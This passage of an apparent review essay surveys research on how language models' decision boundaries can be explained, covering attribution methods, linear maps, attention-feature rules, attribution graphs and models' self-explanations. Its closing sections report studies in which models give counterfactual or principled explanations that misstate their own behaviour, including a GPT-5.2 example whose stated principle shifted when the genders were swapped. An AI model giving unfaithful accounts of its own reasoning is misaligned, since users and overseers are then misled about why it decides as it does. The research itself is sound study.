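*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) also splits the logit difference between a target and a foil into contributions from the input tokens.

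### Long answers

Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to failed answers on standard tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and AI agent tasks. They looked for the first token where each answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would lead to a correct answer.

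This requirement is strict, but it connects the choice of one token to the outcome of the whole answer. Only about 21% of the 926 failures met the conditions. The share was lowest for agent tasks (17%), whose inputs averaged over 12,000 tokens, and highest for mathematics (41%). Tan and colleagues conclude that the attributions are informative for some failures but do not apply to all.

They also left out failures where the wrong token led by a logit difference of 1 or less, partly because rounding can shift the difference by about 0.5. This makes the attributions more reliable but removes the failures closest to a tie, where a small change to the prompt might have corrected the answer.

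*DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps a finished response fixed and measures how masking parts of the prompt changes the probability of a chosen passage in that response. The contributions of the masked tokens add up to the total change. The method works for answers of any length, but a lower probability for the original response doesn't show what the model would write instead.

### Boundaries set by examples in the prompt

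In in-context learning, a model classifies a new case from labelled examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, so its decision boundary depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) drew such boundaries for tasks with two numerical features in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They gave each model up to 256 labelled points, then asked it to classify every point on a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries per picture.

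Every model tested, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented decision regions, even when a straight line could separate the two classes. Adding examples raised the accuracy but didn't remove the fragments. Reordering the 32 examples, renaming the classes or storing the weights with 4 bits instead of 8 also moved the boundary.

Training a model on 1,000 similar tasks smoothed its boundaries more when the training changed the attention layers or the embeddings than when it changed only the output layer. This fits the geometry, because the earlier layers determine how the boundary bends.

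Fragmented regions are hard to summarise. The rule "class A if the first number is larger" could agree with a model on most of the grid but miss every stray patch. An explanation computed for one ordering of the examples may also not hold for another. But these were models from 2024 or earlier, classifying arbitrary points.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found a much steadier boundary in a more familiar task. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 predict from age and education whether someone earned over $50,000. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary.

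### Linear formulas for a single prompt

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write a language model's calculation for one prompt as a linear map. The method fixes the terms that make the calculation nonlinear, including the attention weights, at their values for that prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, the map reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

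In the attention example, freezing the share at x = 2 gives the formula 0.88 × x. This formula gives the correct output at x = 2, but at x = 1 it gives 0.88 instead of 0.73. Even at x = 2, its slope is 0.88, while the true slope is about 1.09.

Golden's map therefore gives less information about the boundary than the local formula of a ReLU network, which holds throughout an activation region and contains the true gradient. Despite the paper's title, Golden acknowledges that the map is nearly exact only at the prompt itself, not around it. Accuracy at a single point is also weak evidence, since any output at one nonzero input equals some matrix times that input.

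The map is more useful for explaining the model's processing. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the map's strongest directions corresponded to words such as "most", the token the model predicted.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes activation regions, which it calls polytopes, as the basic units for understanding a network, instead of single neurons or directions. It predicts that the edges of these regions reflect boundaries between meanings. If so, the edges could show where the processing changes in a way people would recognise.

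But an edge is not necessarily a decision boundary, as the second loan network showed. In a language model, attention can also change the calculation, and therefore the answer, even when no unit switches.

### Rules for attention features

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small. They first used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's values as a combination of learned features, with only a few active at a time. Their rules predict when a feature in the output of an attention head is active, and they take three forms:

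- A *skip-gram* rule requires one token followed later by another. For example, one feature is active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An *absence* rule describes what suppresses a feature. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, but "twitter" suppresses it.
- A *counting* rule depends on how often a word occurs. One feature becomes more active when "games" appears several times.

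In one study, about 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all. It left out weak activations, so a good score shows little about exactly where a feature turns on.

Absence rules matter, as counterfactuals do, because someone who reads only texts that activate the web-address feature would not discover that "twitter" suppresses it. The researchers tested such effects by adding up to four copies of a suppressing word to the start of texts, and the average activation fell with each copy. It is unclear how common these rules are, since the abstract reports them in over a quarter of features and the results section reports them in most skip-gram features.

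None of these rules predicts the model's next token, which depends on many features across many layers. Combining the features' rules could multiply the number of conditions, as it did in DeepRED. The layers between the attention layers also need their own descriptions, which Friedman and colleagues leave to future work.

### Attribution graphs

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes circuit tracing, which attributes an output to learned internal features as well as to the input. Researchers build a replacement model in which transcoders, networks trained to imitate parts of the original, break its calculations into features that are mostly inactive. They then draw an attribution graph for a single prompt, which links the prompt's tokens to the active features and those features to candidate next tokens. The weight of each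 link measures how much one item contributes to the next.

In the terms of Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, the graph explains processing, using parts that come from an explanation of representation. It also applies only to its prompt. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement model freezes attention, so the graph doesn't show how a different prompt would change the attention shares. The replacement in *ADAG* (2026), a system that writes descriptions of such graphs, likewise preserves the output only for the specific input.

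Suppose a graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" runs from "Dallas" through a feature for Texas to "Austin". The graph shows how the model reached "Austin" but not what would have changed the answer. If a researcher suppresses the Texas feature and the model still outputs "Austin", the boundary lies further away or in another direction. If the model outputs another city, the intervention has crossed the boundary, but in the space of internal features. Someone who wants to change the prompt still has to find words with the same effect.

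Recent work increasingly judges attributions by whether they predict the effects of interventions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the observed effects of a stated set of interventions to within a given tolerance. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, removes features from the original model as well as the replacement model, because a circuit graph can be consistent with the replacement and still be wrong about the original.

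But a correct prediction about a score may not be enough to predict an answer:

- *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) removes prompt sentences in order of their attribution and measures how fast the probability of the original output falls. Its graphs beat simpler attributions in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by an average of 11%, but the test doesn't record when the answer changes.
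- *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) tests predictions of how an intervention changes the logit difference between two tokens. It chooses the pair in advance, which avoids jumps when a new rival takes the lead. For the same reason, the test would miss a case like "review" overtaking both "approve" and "refuse".

The size of an attribution's error matters most near the decision boundary. Suppose the logit difference is 1 and an attribution predicts that removing a sentence will lower it by 1.2. If that prediction can be off by 0.5, it doesn't establish whether the answer will change.

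Hanna and Ameisen (2026) came closer to testing the decision itself, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. They studied whether models prepare a rhyming word before reaching the end of a line. To count as evidence, an internal feature had to predict the word before the model wrote it and causally affect that word.

### What models write about their own boundaries

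A user can also ask a model what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested seven models on predictions of income, house prices and heart disease, using two to four features per task. They had each model classify every possible combination of feature values, up to 1,936 per task. This gave them each model's whole decision boundary, so they could check whether a model's suggested change flipped its answer and whether a smaller change would have been enough.

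When asked for any change that would flip the answer, the models nearly always suggested one that worked, but it usually went much further than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, most of their suggestions failed. On income, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, whose success rate fell from 100% to around 40%. Overshoot is how much further than necessary the successful changes went, as a percentage of the largest possible distance.

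| Task | Overshoot, any change | Exact minimum, any change | Overshoot, smallest change | Exact minimum, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 16% | 4% | 2% | 26% |
| House prices | 42% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Heart disease | 50% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

For house prices, o3 often suggested the largest house in the dataset. This is like telling P that the lender would refuse someone with debt 5 and five missed payments, which is true but doesn't help P find the limit.

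Neither an unstable boundary nor bad arithmetic explains the failures. On the income task, 91% of Llama's failed suggestions also failed under all 50 wordings of the prompt, and o3 made no mistakes in 1,000 distance-comparison tests. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found that it treated the task as predicting some other model's boundary. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

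Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging trend in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences just enough to reverse the models' own classifications. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

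However, a larger model could succeed by writing a review that any competent reader would call negative, without special information about its own boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original text but could not check whether a smaller edit would have worked. Asking a model to identify its reasons first made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence people marked, but fewer of them changed the answer.

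Self-explanations do better when the task is to predict answers to similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them real records that differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of their errors.

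Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer achieved 88% to 95% of the improvement, so much of this benefit doesn't depend on self-knowledge. The remaining advantage of a model's own explanations was consistent across all five model families, but small. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own decision-making.

The two results are compatible, because an explanation that mentions age can help someone predict answers for much older patients without giving the age at which the answer changes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with human users as well as language models, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe its results as positive.

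Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.
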